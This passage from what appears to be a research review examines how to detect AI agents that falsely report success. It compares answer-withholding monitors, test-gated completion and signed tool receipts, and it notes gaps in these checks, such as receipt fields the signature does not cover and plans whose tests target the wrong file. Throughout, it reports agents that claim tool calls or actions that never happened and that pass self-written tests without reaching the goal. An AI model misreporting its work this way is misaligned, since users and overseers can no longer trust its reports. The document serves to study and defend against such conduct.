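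With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld the answer on 33.5% of 600 tasks. The share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, as scored by string matching. To see how much of this drop came from recognising errors, Gurram compared it with withholding the same number of answers at random. If an agent answers a share e of its tasks wrongly and a monitor withholds a random share a of its answers, the expected share of wrong answers is

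e × (1 − a) = 0.558 × 0.665 = 37.1%.

Random withholding would therefore have achieved about 19 of the 23 points.

The monitor's remaining advantage disappeared when Gurram rescored the runs with the program that compares each run with the correct tool results. The program could score 475 of the tasks, and the monitor had withheld the answer on 186 of them. In the comparison run without the monitor, the agent answered 100 of those 186 tasks wrongly. Picking 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers, because the agent got about 70% of all 475 tasks wrong in that run. Correct answers fell from 144 without the monitor to 41 with it.

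Part of this gap is chance, because two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini receive different labels on about 15% of tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that the monitor is worse than random, but it gives no reason to think it is better.

Under string matching, the agent had been wrong in 85% of the cases where the monitor withheld an answer because of failed calls, but in only 24% of those where it withheld one because of unsupported numbers. The second rate was well below the overall error rate, partly because the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values. But the failed-call rule depended on a flaw in the harness, which did not tell the model which parameters each tool needed. When Gurram added this information, the rule applied in only 2.7% of runs.

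Neither rule addresses the main failures in Gurram's study. When Gurram altered an argument of the first call, the call still ran normally, so the rule about failed calls applied in 3.2% of runs, compared with 3.5% without the alteration. The monitor also could not detect results that an agent reported without calling a tool, because it had no tool output to compare them with. Its one clear advantage is speed, at about 7 microseconds per run. Gurram suggests comparing the arguments of each executed call, such as the city name, with the user's request, but has not yet tested this fairly.

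Kaynar and colleagues' Monitor passes the same test. Across the four agents, honest failures and fabrications both became less common, so withholding answers can't explain the improvement. For Claude Haiku 4.5, though, the published changes imply that honest failures rose by 12.6 points. Withholding that many answers at random would have removed about 9.7 points of correct answers and 2.9 of fabrications. With the Monitor, correct answers fell by 5.7 points and fabrications by 6.9, which is better than chance.

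A stricter approach is to block any claim of success that no test has confirmed. In the system that Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, describes, a model first turns the goal into a series of stages, each with a test that a program can run. The agent can report "done" only if every test on its path has run and passed. If G is the goal and g_s the condition for stage s, Deng proves that "done" implies G on three assumptions:

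- a test for stage s passes only if g_s is true;
- the agent can't reach "done" without passing the tests;
- the conditions g_s together imply G.

Deng compared three systems on 1,050 runs each, most of them attempts to fix real software bugs. Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95% of runs. Reflexion, in which an agent reflects on its failures and tries again, did so in 8.10%. StateFlow did so in 25.05%. Like Autopilot, it guides the agent through fixed stages, but it does not require the tests that Autopilot does.

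The third assumption is the weak one, because a language model writes the plan. In an earlier trial, the task required a file called `hello.py`, but the model wrote tests for `hellopy.py`. The agent passed those tests without achieving the goal.

Autopilot can also fail to report a real success. In a pilot with four small programming tasks, it wrote four correct programs but reported only two as done, because it ran out of time before the last test on the other two. An ordinary ReAct agent correctly reported all four. A system that never reports success would have a false-success rate of zero, so an evaluation also has to count the real successes that a system fails to report.

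### Signed records of tool calls

In the Claude Code sessions where the model claimed to have done things it had not, users found out by checking the program's log. Several researchers have automated this check with receipts that the model cannot forge.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system in which the software that runs each tool also writes a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the input and output, the number of results, and a few facts extracted from the output. The software signs it with a secret key that the model never receives:

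signature = HMAC(key, id | tool | hash(input) | hash(output) | time).

HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The model has to label each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it, and a program checks the claim against that receipt. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the claim fails the check.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,200 responses with an inserted error and 600 without one.

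| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types average 87%, and the types were equally common. Real errors may also be harder to detect than ones inserted into otherwise correct answers. Depending on the model, 8% to 15% of responses lacked the required labels, and NabaOS treats such responses as unsupported.

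A model that only writes text can't change the harness's log, so an unsigned log would allow the same comparison. The signature matters when other software could alter the log, such as a malicious plugin or an agent with access to the harness's files. The signature in Basu's formula doesn't cover the number of results or the extracted facts, which the program compares with the answer. Someone could change those fields without invalidating the signature, although the program could detect this by recalculating them from the original output.

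*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) keeps the receipt-signing key in a separate process between the agent and its tools, so that neither can forge a receipt. The log distinguishes calls that succeeded from those that failed, never ran or crashed. A small language model finds sentences in the reply that claim a completed action, and a program then checks the log for a successful call of the same kind with the same target, such as the same file or email address.

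The system was right on 93.2% of 250 saved examples. On 60 live runs, it caught 25 of the 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. That many false alarms would be a serious problem where false claims are rare. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 replies contained a false claim, the system would catch about 48 of them and flag about 363 sound replies.

A correct record can also be attached to the wrong claim. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, link each claim to its exact place in the answer, the passage that supports it, the version of the source, and the steps that led to it. Their program detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap one of these parts for another. When someone moved a claim to a different record, checking the linked record caught the swap in 99% of cases, compared with 18% for citations and a separate log.

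However, an intact record doesn't prove that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues also tested 16 claims that shared words with their source but had no support in it. The records were intact, and a simple word-matching test accepted all 16. A more careful test of meaning still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a separate set of 384 pairs.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, and Google signs the reasoning and function calls of Gemini 3. These signatures let each developer confirm that its own model wrote the text and that nobody has changed it. A signed function call shows that the model requested a tool, but not that the tool ran or what it returned.

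Even a signed record of the result can't show that the result was true or complete. Basu and Maxwell both say their systems can't catch a tool that returns false data. If a tool returned only half a table, a valid receipt would support the $32,000 total just as well as the unsigned log does.

### From an alarm to a correction

Wang and colleagues considered a wider range of controls. For each of their 95 failed multi-agent runs, the model that annotated the run also judged which controls could have detected the error and acted on it. It could select more than one control per run, and it marked one as the most direct.

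| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
| A precise statement of the task, fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| A rule for stopping runs that make no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded sources for stored facts | 38% | 20 runs |
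| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agent with a control in place, so none of these figures measures how well a control works. They define the judge as one that reads evidence against the error, so the 74% follows largely from their finding that 72% of the runs contained such evidence. A real judge would have to recognise the crucial line without knowing that the run would fail. Recorded sources were most often the most direct control because many runs began with a fabrication, which a rule against storing unsourced claims might have stopped.

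Detecting an error is not enough to correct it. Magentic-One can detect when its agents are going in circles, but its new plans still contained the false belief that caused the loop. In 14 other runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", but no agent acted on it.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the agent would have repeated the error because the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule. To be useful, an alarm therefore has to interrupt the agent and replace its false belief. ACCORD does part of this by deleting the rejected action and adding the contrary evidence, but a false belief from an earlier step would stay in the history.

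A check can also interrupt an agent that is about to correct itself. Duan and colleagues examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs on desktop and web tasks and found that agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. The recovery rate was 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. We can't tell from these runs whether interrupting the agents would have done harm.

The harm from waiting to correct an error depends on what the agent does next. An agent that has clicked on the wrong field can usually be left to notice its mistake, but a payment based on a misread result needs to be stopped before the agent sends it. This is a good reason to place the most resource-intensive checks before actions that the agent cannot undo.
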